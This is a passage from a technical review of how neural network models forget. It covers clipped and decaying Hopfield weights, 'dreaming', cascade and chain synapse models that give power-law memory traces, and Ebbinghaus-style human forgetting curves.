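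We can see how the walls erase a memory by comparing two copies of the same weight, one that moved up a step when a certain pattern arrived and one that moved down a step. Each later pattern moves both copies in the same direction, so they stay two steps apart until a pattern pushes one of them into a wall. That copy stays where it is while the other moves one step closer. After this has happened twice, the copies are identical, and the weight no longer holds any information about the pattern. Different weights reach the walls at different times, so the trace, averaged over all the weights, fades smoothly.

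Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, gives the trace of a pattern of age t as

(8/π²) · (e^(−u) + e^(−9u)/9 + e^(−25u)/25 + …), where u = π²t/(8A²N).

The trace starts at 1. All terms after the first soon become negligible, and the trace then decays exponentially, falling by a factor of e every 0.81A²N patterns. This time grows as A² because the distance a random walk covers grows only as the square root of the number of steps, so a weight takes four times as long to travel between walls that are twice as far apart.

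The bound also determines the interference. After many patterns, a weight is equally likely to have any value between −A and A, so its variance is A²/3. The typical interference is therefore A/√3 relative to the signal from the newest pattern. This interference is the same whichever pattern the network is trying to recall, because a single pattern makes up a negligible part of the total. Lepre stresses that old memories become harder to recall because their signal fades while the interference stays the same.

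The table applies these formulas to a network of 10,000 neurons with A = 0.35. The interference is 0.20 throughout, and a memory needs a trace about 2.7 times as large.

| Age of the pattern | Trace | Trace divided by interference | Recallable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 4.9 | yes |
| 100 | 0.77 | 3.8 | yes |
| 300 | 0.61 | 3.0 | yes |
| 500 | 0.49 | 2.4 | no |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 1.5 | no |
| 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.5 | no |

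With a very small bound, the network has little interference but forgets quickly. As the bound grows, traces last longer but interfere more, until the network keeps so many old traces that they obscure even recent patterns. Lepre found that the best compromise is a bound of about 0.35, which gives a horizon of 0.0405N, or 405 patterns in this example. At the horizon, the network still recalls the pattern with an overlap of 0.97, meaning about 1.5% of its neurons are wrong.

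Clipping, like decay, prevents total collapse only with suitable parameters. In Lepre's solution, even the newest pattern is unrecallable when the bound A is above 0.755. Earlier work had put this limit at about 0.7. Lepre attributes the difference partly to how few patterns remain recallable in this range (only 0.0025N at A = 0.7) and partly to the definition of recall. In simulations, Parisi counted a pattern as remembered only if at most 2% of the neurons ended up wrong, but patterns recalled just below A = 0.755 have about 5% errors.

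Random noise in the neurons shortens the memory but doesn't change the best bound much. In Lepre's calculations, the strongest noise in this comparison cut the horizon to about a tenth of its noise-free value, but the best bound stayed near 0.35. Like the original theory of the unlimited network, the theory assumes replica symmetry, so its results are approximate when there is little noise. Lepre checked them by training networks of up to 6,400 neurons with the clipping rule. Without noise, small networks remembered somewhat more than predicted, especially with large bounds, but the difference shrank as the networks grew. The measured horizons agreed with the theory when extrapolated to very large networks.

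### The cost of learning without end

Forgetting the oldest memories first greatly reduces how much a network can hold at once. With unlimited weights, a network of 10,000 neurons can hold about 1,380 random patterns, but it loses them all if it stores many more. With decaying weights, it can always recall about the latest 500, and with clipped weights, about the latest 400. Behn and colleagues also report a capacity of about 0.04 patterns per neuron, or 400 for a network this size, for a rule that slows the growth of weights smoothly instead of stopping it at a fixed limit.

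Mézard and colleagues showed that any rule that makes traces weaken with age must lose some capacity. A pattern can be recalled only if its trace is strong enough relative to the interference, which depends on the sum of all the squared traces. The network therefore holds the most patterns when every remembered pattern has exactly the trace it needs and every forgotten pattern has none. The unlimited network achieves this at its capacity, where all traces are equal. A network with decaying weights gives its newest patterns stronger traces than they need and keeps remnants of patterns it can no longer recall. At the best decay rate, those remnants cause about 37% of the variance of the interference. In the limit of nearly perfect recall, the capacity is lower than that of the unlimited network by a factor of e, about 2.7.

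Clipping gives a slightly shorter horizon than decay because it adds noise. Lepre showed that a clipped weight is a sum of fading patterns plus a part that depends on products of three or more patterns and acts like a fixed random weight. This part accounts for about 16% of the variance of the interference. Without it, the horizon would be about 0.048N, close to the figure for decaying weights.

The loss of capacity also depends on the network seeing each pattern only once. Mézard and colleagues found that if the network repeatedly goes through the same set of patterns and changes its weights very little each time, its capacity approaches that of the unlimited network. The traces barely decay between showings, so they stay almost equal. They also found that a pattern that returns often enough is never forgotten, even when all the other patterns are new. This fits Gros's description of fading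 memory, in which old memories are lost only if they are seldom reactivated.

A more complicated learning rule doesn't necessarily let a network store many more patterns. In *From statistical inference to a differential learning rule for stochastic neural networks*, Saglietti, Gerace and colleagues (2018) tested a rule that adjusts the weights until the network can sustain on its own the activity that an outside stimulus first imposed. They showed each pattern until it was stable and never showed it again. In simulations with up to N = 800 noisy neurons, the network retained slightly more than 0.05N patterns. The same rule reached about 0.3N under another researcher's looser definition of recall, so capacities are comparable only if they are measured with the same definition.

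### Recovering capacity by "dreaming"

A clipped network can hold more if it also weakens some of the states it settles into by itself. *Dreaming improves memorization in a Hopfield model with bounded synaptic strength* (Marinari, Rossi and Zamponi, 2026) tests a method that Hopfield, David Feinstein and Richard Palmer proposed in 1983. After learning, the network starts from a random state and runs until it settles. The method then applies the Hebbian rule in reverse to make that final state slightly less stable. Many of these final states are mixtures that match no stored pattern. The network reaches these mixtures more often than it reaches strong memories, so repeating the procedure weakens the mixtures more.

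In a network of 200 neurons with a bound of 0.4, each dream changed the weights by a hundredth as much as learning a pattern did. When the network had been trained on many more patterns than it could store, the right amount of dreaming raised the number it could recall from about 0.05N to about 0.15N, or from roughly 10 patterns to 30. Marinari and colleagues also simulated larger networks at a load of 0.4 patterns per neuron. Extrapolating the results to infinite size, they estimated a capacity of 0.043N without dreaming and 0.139N with it.

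These figures measure whether memories are stable, which is an easier test than completing a damaged pattern. Marinari and colleagues started the network from an exact copy of each pattern and counted the pattern as recalled if at most 2% of the neurons changed, or four neurons in a network of 200. Too much dreaming erased all the memories.

With dreaming, the clipped network has a capacity of 0.139N, almost the same as an unlimited network without dreaming. But dreaming also helps unlimited networks, and in the same study one with dreaming could recall about 0.8N patterns before it collapsed. The clipped network still holds far fewer patterns, but it keeps working when more arrive.

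Marinari and colleagues argue that clipping also makes dreaming easier to tune. An unlimited network that alternated learning and dreaming worked well only if the two were closely balanced. A clipped network worked over a wide range, with the best results at 20 to 40 learning steps and 50 to 120 dreaming steps per cycle. They suggest that evolution could find such a broad optimum more easily. But in these experiments the network learned patterns drawn repeatedly at random from a fixed set, so the same settings may not suit a network that sees each pattern only once.

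### Old memories that never settle

In the networks described so far, recall ends in a fixed state. Pereira-Obilinovic, Aljadeff and Brunel (2023), in *Forgetting Leads to Chaos in Attractor Networks*, found that in some networks this is true only of recent memories. Their network has decaying weights and half-active patterns, but its neurons have continuously varying activity, and each receives connections from only K others, a small fraction of the network. When it recalls an older memory, its activity never stops fluctuating. The fluctuations are chaotic, meaning that they are irregular and tiny disturbances change their course. But the overall activity still resembles the stored pattern, so the memory remains readable.

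A network of a million neurons with about 28 connections each illustrates this. Given the pattern stored one step earlier, the network settled into a fixed state. Given a pattern stored five steps earlier, it fluctuated around that memory. Given a pattern stored ten steps earlier, it ended up in a more recent memory instead.

This last result is a different kind of failure from the loss of all recall, because the network still recalls a stored memory, but not the one that was cued. The old memory's recall state still exists, but it is unstable. Recent patterns have stronger traces, so if the network's state leans slightly toward one of them, that lean grows until the network recalls that pattern instead.

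An intermediate decay time again works best. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found the longest horizon, about 0.18K patterns, at a decay time of about 0.6K. At that setting, the network recalls recent memories as fixed states and older ones as chaotic states. If decay is somewhat slower, even the newest memory is chaotic, and when the decay time exceeds about 1.58K, the network can't recall anything.

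The horizon is proportional to K, so it can be very short even in a huge network. With 28 connections per neuron, the horizon of 0.18K is about five patterns. Chaotic recall may require very sparse connections. In simulations of the same network without decay, recall failed in more densely connected versions before it could become chaotic.

A follow-up study, *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks* (Benedetti, Brunel and colleagues, 2025), found that interference from other memories can sometimes help recall. It used a learning rule fitted to recordings of neurons in the cortex. While the network recalls one memory, its state also slightly resembles many others, and these resemblances are called spurious overlaps. In the classic Hopfield model, they only add random noise, which pushes different neurons in different directions. Under the fitted rule,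 they also reduce the average input to all neurons.

This reduction has little effect on the neurons that should be strongly active, because their input is well above the threshold. It mainly silences the others, which leaves less activity to cause interference. In the calculation, neurons that should have been quiet made up 3–5% of the highly active ones. When Benedetti and colleagues removed the reduction from their equations, that share rose to 20–25% and the network remembered less. With the reduction, the horizon in their main example was about 0.23 patterns per connection.

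This benefit does not extend to Gros's strict form of distributed coding. Only a minority of neurons are highly active during recall in this network, and the benefit disappears under classic rules, whose positive and negative weight changes balance. The limits on decay are the same as in the other networks. If the weights decay too slowly, the network can't recall anything.

### A smooth trace with a sharp horizon

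All these networks keep their recent memories but lose the old ones abruptly. In the clipped network of 10,000 neurons, a memory's trace is at about 54% of its original strength when recall fails, and it changes by only about 0.1% from one pattern to the next. Yet in a very large network, the overlap drops from 0.97 to zero at a single age. Benedetti and colleagues found a similar jump in their network.

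The same feedback that makes the unlimited network collapse causes this forgetting, but it takes over when a memory reaches a certain age rather than when the network reaches a certain load. In small networks of either kind, chance differences between patterns make the limit slightly less sharp.

Older memories need more accurate cues even before they reach the horizon, because their basins of attraction are smaller. A pattern's basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the network reaches that pattern. In simulations of Parisi's network, *Forgetting memories and their attractiveness* (Marinari, 2019) found that this basin shrinks exponentially with the pattern's age.

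Traces in these networks decay exponentially, so the networks have fading memory in Gros's looser sense but not in the strict sense given in the footnote. In the clipped network, the trace falls from 54% at the horizon to about 1.4% at ten times that age. A power-law decline requires synapses with more internal states than a single weight can provide.

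## When does a memory trace fade as a power law?

A memory trace fades as a power law when the changes that make it up disappear on many time scales. In the networks of the previous section, every weight followed the same rule at the same speed, and the traces decayed exponentially. A network can get many time scales by mixing fast and slow synapses, or by giving every synapse several internal states. Theorists designed such synapses mainly because of a trade-off in learning speed. A synapse that changes easily stores a new memory well but soon loses it to later ones, while one that resists change keeps old memories but barely stores new ones.

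### Scale invariance

A scale-invariant trace shrinks by the same proportion each time the memory's age is multiplied by a given factor. For example, a trace that equals 1 at age 1 and halves whenever the age quadruples is 1/2 at age 4, 1/4 at age 16 and 1/8 at age 64. At each of these ages, the trace equals 1 divided by the square root of the age.

The same argument works for any proportion. If a tenfold increase in age multiplies the trace by 10^(−k), then j such increases multiply it by 10^(−jk), so the trace at age t = 10^j is t^(−k) times its value at age 1. Doubling the age must follow the same exponent, because ten doublings multiply the age by 1,024, nearly the same as the 1,000 from three tenfold increases, and longer runs can match even more closely. A scale-invariant trace that never rises with age must therefore follow a power law, t^(−k), where k can vary.

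A pure power law is infinite at age zero, so a realistic trace follows one only after some starting period. An example is 1/(1 + t/100), where the age t is the number of memories stored since. This trace and the exponential e^(−t/100) both start at 1 and at first shrink at the same rate. They are still similar at age 100, at 0.50 and 0.37, but by age 1,000 the first has fallen to 0.091 and the exponential to 0.000045.

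The difference comes from the share of the remaining trace that each new memory removes. For the exponential, this share is always 1%. For 1/(1 + t/100), it is 1/(100 + t), which falls as the memory ages, from 1% at the start to 0.5% at age 100 and 0.09% at age 1,000.

### Why two-state synapses fail

The early theory of associative memory let weights grow without limit. Fusi (2021), in *Memory capacity of neural network models*, traces the discovery of this theory's weakness to a project around 1990 that tried to put an associative network on an electronic chip. Daniel Amit, one of the physicists who calculated the 0.138 limit, led the project. The chip's synapses had little memory of their own, and new memories overwrote old ones so fast that the network could store practically nothing.

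*A Mathematical Analysis of Memory Lifetime in a simple Network Model* (2019) describes a model that Amit and Fusi analysed in 1994, in which each neuron and synapse has only two states. The network learns a stream of random stimuli while forgetting the earlier ones. This avoids the blackout of the unlimited Hopfield network, but the memories are very short-lived.

Fusi, Drew and Abbott (2005), in *Cascade Models of Synaptically Stored Memories*, give a short version of the calculation. A new memory calls for a change in each of S synapses, and each synapse carries it out with probability q. The trace is then proportional to qS. A two-state synapse that changes again keeps no record of its earlier state, so later memories erase the trace. If they reach each synapse at random times, once per memory on average, the share of synapses still untouched after t memories is e^(−qt). The same changes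 make the total fluctuate by about √S. The trace relative to these fluctuations, its signal-to-noise ratio, is therefore

q√S · e^(−qt).

Fusi and colleagues count a memory as lost when this ratio falls to 1, which happens after ln(q√S)/q memories. With S = 1,000,000 synapses, √S is 1,000, and the choice of q has these effects:

- With q = 1, the ratio starts at 1,000, but the memory lasts for only about 7 further memories.
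- With q = 0.01, the ratio starts at 10 and the memory lasts for about 230.
- With the best value, q = e/√S or about 0.0027, the memory lasts for √S/e, or about 370. The ratio then starts at only 2.7.

The starting value at the best q is always e, however many synapses there are. A billion synapses would extend the lifetime to about 11,600 memories, but each new memory would still start barely above the noise. Fusi and colleagues object that real memories are vivid at first and fade later. With q = 1 the trace starts strong, but its lifetime grows only with the logarithm of S, so extra synapses help very little. If each synapse changes every five seconds, as Fusi and colleagues roughly estimate from neurons' firing rates, a million fast synapses hold a memory for about 30 seconds and a billion for about a minute.

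Fusi and Larry Abbott showed in 2007 that if a synapse must cross m levels of strength to get from one limit to the other, the memory lifetime increases by a factor of at most m² and still grows only logarithmically with S. Limits that gradually slow a weight's growth also give a logarithmic lifetime. The clipped weights of the previous section avoid this only because their number of levels grows as √N. Fusi cites an estimate that real synapses have no more than about 26 distinguishable strengths. The gain from extra levels also depends on an accurate balance between strengthening and weakening. In simulations by Fusi and colleagues with 15 levels, even small imbalances removed most of the gain.

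### How exponentials add up to a power law

Suppose the network has many groups of two-state synapses whose values of q are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that as many synapses have q between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. The number of synapses near any q is then proportional to 1/q. A group with probability q contributes a trace proportional to q · e^(−qt), so the factors q and 1/q cancel when the groups are added together. The total trace is therefore proportional to the integral of e^(−qt) over q, which is 1/t.

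Twenty groups of equal size are enough to check this. Let q be 1 in the first group, 1/2 in the next, then 1/4, and so on. The sum of the twenty terms q · e^(−qt) is 0.144 at age 10, 0.0144 at age 100 and 0.00144 at age 1,000. The sum falls tenfold each time the age grows tenfold, although each group's own term decays exponentially. At age 10, most of the trace is in groups whose q lies between about 1/4 and 1/32. By age 100, those groups have lost nearly all of their share, and most of what remains is in slower groups. Their trace is weaker because fewer of their synapses changed initially.

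The exponent depends on the proportions of fast and slow synapses. If the number of synapses near q is proportional to q^(k−2), the same integral gives a trace proportional to t^(−k). The power law always holds only at ages between the fastest and slowest time scales in the mixture. At ages beyond the slowest time scale, the trace decays exponentially.

The exponent of the decay, k, determines how much a memory's lifetime grows with the number of synapses, S. If the signal-to-noise ratio starts near √S and falls as t^(−k), it reaches 1 at an age of about S^(1/(2k)). The lifetime, measured as this age, is proportional to √S when k = 1 and to S when k = 1/2.

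But when separate groups of synapses produce a decay of 1/√t, the ratio starts below √S, because most of the synapses have to be slow and slow synapses contribute little to a new memory. In a supplement to *Computational principles of biological memory* (2015), Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi calculate that the initial ratio then grows only as the fourth root of S, and the lifetime only as √S. Mixing independent synapses can produce almost any smooth forgetting curve, but it can't make the lifetime grow faster than √S. The designs that follow put the different time scales inside each synapse and let them interact.

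### The cascade model

In the cascade model of Fusi and colleagues, a synapse still has only two strengths, weak and strong, but each strength has n levels. The levels differ in how easily the synapse changes, a property neuroscientists call metaplasticity.

If storing a memory requires a synapse to switch to the other strength, a synapse at level 1 always does so. The probability of switching halves with each deeper level, to 1/2 at level 2 and 1/4 at level 3, apart from a small correction at the last level. A synapse that switches always lands at level 1 of its new strength. If storing a memory requires strengthening and the synapse is already strong, it stays strong but may move one level deeper, with probability 1 from level 1, 1/2 from level 2, and so on. Weak synapses respond to weakening in the same way.

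Suppose a synapse has just become strong and the next two memories also call for strengthening. The first moves it to level 2, and the second moves it to level 3 half of the time. At level 3, a memory that calls for weakening has only a one-in-four chance of weakening the synapse. If it does, the synapse returns to level 1, where synapses are easiest to change. Without this reset, synapses would gradually sink to the deepest levels and stop learning.

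When strengthening and weakening are equally common, these probabilities keep the same number of synapses at every level. The easily changed ones give a new memory a strong trace, and the deep ones preserve part of it. Since only the top few levels contribute much at first, the initial strength is proportional to 1/n. Each added level therefore weakens new memories slightly, but it also doubles the longest time scale. Fusi and colleagues fitted the signal-to-noise ratio in their simulations with

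12√S / (5n(1 + t^(3/4))),

which holds until the slowest level begins to lose its trace and the decay becomes exponential. For 100,000 synapses, five levels were too few, ten were best and fifteen weakened the trace without a useful gain in lifetime.

For a million synapses, this formula gives the best result with 12 levels. The ratio starts at about 200, and the memory lasts until about 1,200 others have been stored. The lifetime is three times that of the best two-state synapse, and the initial trace is more than 70 times as strong, so the cascade's main benefit is the strength of new memories.

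To illustrate the power law, Fusi and colleagues estimate that with a change every five seconds and an exponent of 3/4, a million synapses would hold a memory for about 14 hours and a billion for almost 60 days. These estimates leave out the numerical coefficient in their formula. Including it shortens the lifetimes to about an hour and a half for a million synapses and about four days for a billion.

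The particular probabilities aren't critical. Fusi and colleagues ran a computer search for better ones, which started from random values and kept changes that lengthened the memory. The search found many solutions that performed about equally well. Some beat the original over a limited range of S, by 30% at most, but none was better over the whole range from 100 to 100 million synapses. The cascade also outperformed a mixture of simple synapses with the same range of q. Fusi and colleagues' explanation is that a cascade synapse's history affects how easily it changes, so one that is often strengthened becomes harder to weaken, while each synapse in the mixture always keeps the same q. Part of the cascade's advantage came from its stronger initial trace.

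Later work describes the cascade's decay as 1/t instead of t^(−3/4). In Fusi's review, the memory lifetime grows as √S, whereas the 2005 fit implies S^(2/3). A study of a similar synapse helps explain the 1/t decay.

### What sets the exponent

Mehta and Luck (2011), in *Power-law forgetting in synapses with metaplasticity*, derived the exponent for two versions of a synapse with infinitely many levels. In both, when a memory calls for strengthening, a strong synapse may move one level deeper, and a weak one may move one level up or switch to strong. The versions differ only in where the synapse lands after a switch. In Model I it goes to the top level, as in the cascade. In Model II it stays at the same depth, so an established memory can turn directly into an equally established memory of the opposite kind.

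Two lengths determine the exponent. The dynamical length ξd is the number of levels over which the probability of any move falls by a factor of e. The static length ξs is the number of levels over which the share of synapses found there falls by the same factor, when the synapse receives random input. The argument then has three steps:

1. A single memory changes level n in proportion to how often the synapse is there and how likely it is to move. The trace at that level therefore starts out proportional to e^(−n/ξs) · e^(−n/ξd).
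2. After t random events, the synapse has lost the trace at every level where a move was likely to occur within that time. These are the levels down to a depth of about ξd · ln t.
3. What survives is the trace just below that depth. Putting n = ξd · ln t into the first expression gives t^(−θ), where θ = 1 + ξd/ξs.

In Mehta and Luck's main example both lengths are 5, so the exponent is 2, and their calculations for ages up to 100,000 agree with it in both models. The exponent approaches 1 when ξs is very large, meaning that synapses are spread evenly over all levels. Fusi and colleagues set up the cascade this way, so for a very deep cascade the formula predicts the 1/t decay given in the later descriptions. The exponent of 3/4 comes from a fit to cascades of 5 to 15 levels.

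Learning for longer doesn't change the final exponent. If the synapse receives the same strengthening signal many times in a row, the memory moves deeper, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of repetitions. Afterwards, the memory in Model I decays with the usual exponent. In Model II, it first decays much more steeply, with an exponent of about 5 in one example, before the exponent settles to 2. With a finite number of levels, both models eventually switch to exponential decay, at an age that grows exponentially with the number of levels.

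The initial response of a single synapse is proportional to its probability of switching at the top level. Mehta and Luck don't calculate how lifetime depends on S, but the general rule S^(1/(2k)) gives an estimate for a population of independent synapses whose initial ratio grows as √S. If the exponent k is 2, the lifetime would grow only as the fourth root of S, more slowly than for the best two-state synapses. Adding synapses therefore extends the lifetime little when the exponent is large, even though a power law eventually outlasts any exponential.

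### A chain of coupled variables

In *Computational principles of biological memory*, Benna and Fusi (2015) asked how slowly a memory trace can decay. If a weight is a sum of past changes, each shrunk according to its age, the weight's variance is the sum of the squared traces. For a trace of 1/√t, that sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of memories. If the trace decays as a slower power law, the sum grows much faster and the weight needs a very wide range. A decay of about 1/√t is therefore the slowest that a synapse with a small range can support.

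To get this decay, Benna and Fusi gave each synapse a chain of variables that behave like the liquid levels in a row of beakers joined by tubes. The level in the first beaker represents the synapse's weight. Strengthening the synapse adds liquid to this beaker, and weakening it removes liquid. Liquid then flows between neighbouring beakers until their levels are equal. The last beaker leaks slowly into a reservoir, so old changes eventually disappear.

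In a chain of identical beakers joined by identical tubes, added liquid spreads as heat does along a metal bar. After time t, it has reached a number of beakers proportional to √t, so the level in the first beaker has fallen as 1/√t. This is the desired decay, but it would take too many beakers, because storing a memory for 10,000 times as long requires a chain 100 times as long.

Benna and Fusi shortened the chain by merging beakers. The first stays as it is, the next two become one of double size, the next four become one of quadruple size, and so on. Merging alone speeds up the flow too much, and the trace falls as 1/t. Making each tube half as wide as the one before restores 1/√t. In symbols, if uₖ is the level in beaker k, Cₖ its size and gₖ the width of the tube to the next beaker, then

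Cₖ · (rate of change of uₖ) = gₖ₋₁(uₖ₋₁ − uₖ) + gₖ(uₖ₊₁ − uₖ),

with Cₖ = 2^(k−1) and gₖ = 2^(−k−2). The ratio Cₖ/gₖ sets the time scale of each beaker. It is 8 for the first, 32 for the second and 128 for the third, so each added variable makes the longest memory about four times as long.

Liquid flows in both directions between the beakers, which is the main difference from a mixture of independent synapses. Slow beakers receive the memory from the fast ones and later feed it back to the first beaker, the only one that affects the neurons, so the synapse doesn't need a large population of slow variables that hardly respond to anything new.

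The variables can't be continuous in a real synapse, which may contain only tens of molecules of a given kind. Benna and Fusi therefore restricted each variable to about 40 values and rounded it at random to one of the two nearest, so that the rounding errors averaged to zero. The decay remained close to 1/√t. The slow variables need fewer values than the fast ones, and in one simulation the slowest had only two. This matters because a molecular switch with two stable states can hold its state for years, whereas a quantity with 40 distinguishable values probably can't.

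In this model, the lifetime grows as S/log S and the initial strength as √(S/log S). The table compares the designs at a million synapses. The values for the cascade and the chain come from formulas that their designers fitted to simulations.

| Type of synapse | Decay of the trace | Initial signal-to-noise ratio | Lifetime (memories) | Growth of lifetime with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states, q = 1 | exponential | 1,000 | 7 | log S |
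| Two states, q = 0.01 | exponential | 10 | 230 | log S |
| Two states, best q | exponential | 2.7 | 370 | √S |
| Cascade, 12 levels | t^(−3/4) | 200 | 1,200 | S^(2/3) in the fit, √S in later work |
| Chain, 9 variables | 1/√t | 210 | 42,000 | S/log S |

Benna and Fusi estimate that the improvement over earlier models could approach a factor of ten million in a system as large as the human brain, with about 10¹⁴ synapses. In small systems, the extra variables help little and can even shorten memories, because each one slightly weakens the initial trace.

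### What the long lifetimes depend on

The chain only has to be roughly right. When Benna and Fusi varied the tube widths at random, performance fell modestly, even with a standard deviation half the mean. An imbalance between strengthening and weakening did more damage, lowering the whole forgetting curve considerably while barely changing its shape. Extra leaks also do harm, because any leak faster than the one at the end of the chain introduces a shorter time scale that limits every memory.

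The best decay depends on what is being optimised. Benna and Fusi show that 1/√t maximises the area under the forgetting curve when both age and signal-to-noise ratio are on logarithmic scales, a choice they call arbitrary. If only age is on a logarithmic scale, the best decay is 1/t, as in the cascade. If only the lifetime matters, the best trace stays constant up to some age and then vanishes. This would extend the lifetime by a factor of about log S, but new memories would start barely above the noise, and the weights would need a range proportional to √S.

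In 2013, Subhaneil Lahiri and Surya Ganguli derived an upper limit on a memory's signal-to-noise ratio for any synapse with two strengths and a finite number M of internal states. In Fusi's summary, the limit starts at about √S, falls as e^(−t/M) for about M memories, and then falls as 1/t, so no memory can last longer than about M√S. Lahiri and Ganguli calculated the limit separately for each memory age, and there may be no single synapse that reaches it at every age. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) notes that existing models fall short of the limit.

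The limit helps with the disagreement over the cascade. A cascade has 2n states, and the best n grows only with the logarithm of S, so its lifetime can't grow faster than √S · log S. The S^(2/3) of the original fit would eventually exceed this, so it can only hold over a limited range of S. The chain can do better because its variables combine. Nine variables with 40 values each have 40⁹ joint states, or about 260 trillion, and the 1/t part of the limit applies only to memories older than that. (The chain's weight has more than two values, but Benna and Fusi found that reading only whether it is positive or negative lowers the ratio just slightly.)

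All these lifetimes assume an ideal observer, who knows the strength of every synapse and the changes originally needed to store the memory. No neuron has this information, since each receives signals only through its own synapses. Fusi and colleagues also chose an easy task, recognising that an experience has occurred before, and regard their lifetimes as upper limits for full recall.

The calculations also assume that memories are random and unrelated. Benna and Fusi defend this by arguing that a brain may remove what it already knows from an experience and store only the rest. But *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation* points out that real data violate some of the assumptions behind the power law. Related memories require similar changes at the same synapses, and these changes don't average out as random ones do. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) applied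 the chain model to learning by trial and error because successive changes in such tasks are unlikely to be independent.

### From a smooth trace to a sharp cut-off

A recurrent network can't use all its synapses as an ideal observer would. A fully connected network of N neurons has about N²/2 synapses, but any two neurons receive almost the same inputs, so their synapses don't provide independent evidence. Benna and Fusi therefore count only the N synapses onto a single neuron. A network would need a million neurons to reach the lifetime of 42,000 memories in the table, and it would also have to read its synapses perfectly.

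Recall also requires a ratio greater than 1. In the previous section, the network could settle near the stored pattern only if the trace was at least about 2.7 times the typical interference. Suppose a trace that decays as 1/√t has just fallen to this threshold. The table below follows it as it ages further, and compares the result of a single update from a perfect copy of the pattern with the state in which a large network settles.

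| Age of the memory | Trace divided by interference | Correct neurons after one update | Settled recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the horizon | 2.7 | 99.7% | succeeds |
| twice the horizon | 1.9 | 97% | fails |
| ten times the horizon | 0.85 | 80% | fails |

The trace and the first update both change gradually. Recall fails because of the same feedback of errors that gives exponential traces a sharp horizon. That feedback depends only on the ratio at the moment of recall, not on how the trace decayed up to then.

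Benna and Fusi tested their synapse model in a fully connected Hopfield network of 30,000 neurons. Half of the neurons were active in each pattern on average, and every synapse had four variables with 30 possible values each. To recall a memory, the network started from the stored pattern, or from a copy with a quarter of its neurons flipped, and updated every neuron ten times in random order. It recalled recent memories perfectly and failed on very old ones. At intermediate ages the results varied widely, but the final state was usually either very close to the pattern or very far from it.

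Their other test used a single output neuron with N inputs and no loops. Its accuracy declined smoothly as memories aged. It was right at least 90% of the time for about 0.027N memories, and ideal observer theory also predicts that this number grows in proportion to N.

The Hopfield simulation is the closest case so far to fading memory in Gros's strict sense. The network is recurrent, its coding is distributed, and its traces follow a power law over a range of ages. It satisfies the footnote while still storing new memories if the footnote refers to the trace, but not if it refers to recall, because recall drops abruptly at a certain age.

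The power law gives such a network stronger recent memories than the simpler rules do, but it doesn't increase the number of memories. For 10,000 neurons, Benna and Fusi's fitted formula and a threshold of 2.7 give a horizon of roughly 100 patterns, while decaying or clipped weights reach 400 to 500. The chain's newest trace is about 30 times the interference, compared with four or five times for the simpler rules, and adding neurons doesn't improve the simpler rules' ratio.

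A stronger trace allows recall from a poorer cue. Benna and Fusi showed that, for the single output neuron, the smallest usable overlap between the cue and the stored pattern is inversely proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio. For a 90% chance of the right answer, a ratio of 4 requires an overlap of about 0.32, so up to a third of the cue can be wrong. With a ratio of 30, an overlap of 0.04 is enough, and the cue can be almost random.

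More recent studies of recurrent networks that forget have mostly used simpler synapses. Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues found chaotic recall in a network with a single forgetting time scale, and Lepre's 2026 analysis of clipped weights gives each synapse one variable. Neither study shows how chaotic recall or random noise would affect a network whose traces fade as a power law.

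## Why is human forgetting smooth, and can a recurrent network match it?

A person's chance of recalling a word, a face or an event declines gradually as the memory ages, and the person may forget something from last week but remember something from decades ago. The recurrent networks described so far recall almost everything younger than their memory horizon and almost nothing older, even when the traces in their weights fade slowly. A network can produce a gradual forgetting curve if it reactivates its memories at random, because each memory then fails at a different age. It is less clear that the curve should follow a power law, since psychologists still disagree about whether human forgetting does.

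### The human forgetting curve

Hermann Ebbinghaus measured the first forgetting curve around 1880, with himself as the only subject. He memorised rows of 13 nonsense syllables, waited, and memorised them again. He then calculated his savings, the share of the original effort he was spared the second time. Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, repeated the experiment, and Dros spent 70 hours learning and relearning.

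| Time since learning | Savings, Ebbinghaus | Savings, Dros |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58% | 47% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 36% | 28% |
| 1 day | 34% | 32% |
| 2 days | 28% | 23% |
| 6 days | 25% | 17% |
| 31 days | 21% | 4% |

Both curves drop quickly at first and then much more slowly. They may not be perfectly smooth. Murre and Dros conclude that there is probably a small upward jump at one day, which some researchers attribute to sleep.

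The best-known case for a power law is *On the Form of Forgetting* (Wixted and Ebbesen, 1991). People recalled words or recognised faces, and pigeons had to pick out a stimulus they had seen earlier. The human tests covered time scales from 40 seconds to two weeks. In all three experiments, a power function described the results better than linear, exponential, hyperbolic, logarithmic and exponential-power functions. It also described Ebbinghaus's savings data. According to *Retroactive interference model of forgetting* (2021), most later studies also report a power law, usually with an exponent above 0.1. At least one found that the exponent rises with time, from about 0.1 to 0.5, in which case no single power law fits the whole curve. When a memory becomes ten times older, recall falls to 79% of its earlier value with an exponent of 0.1, and to 32% with an exponent of 0.5.

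Several functions fit forgetting curves closely, so a close fit does not show which one is correct. Murre and Dros analysed the two curves above and two from an earlier German replication. A power function explained at least 97% of the variance in each, but a sum of two exponentials explained more than 99%. The sum has four adjustable parameters and the power function has two, so they also used a score that penalises extra parameters. By that score, the power function was clearly better for Ebbinghaus, the exponentials were clearly better for Dros and one of the German subjects, and the two functions were about equal for the other German subject.

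### What averaging does to the curve

A power law in averaged data can come from people who each forget exponentially. Suppose one person keeps 90% of their remaining memories each day and another keeps 40%. Their average falls by 35% on the first day, 25% on the second and 10% on the tenth. Each person's rate of forgetting stays constant, but the fast forgetter soon has almost no memories left, so the average increasingly reflects the slow one.

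Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, proved that such an average can be an exact power law. Let each person's recall fall as e^(−μt), and let the forgetting rates μ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves with a shape parameter a and a scale parameter b. The average recall is then

(1 + bt)^(−a).

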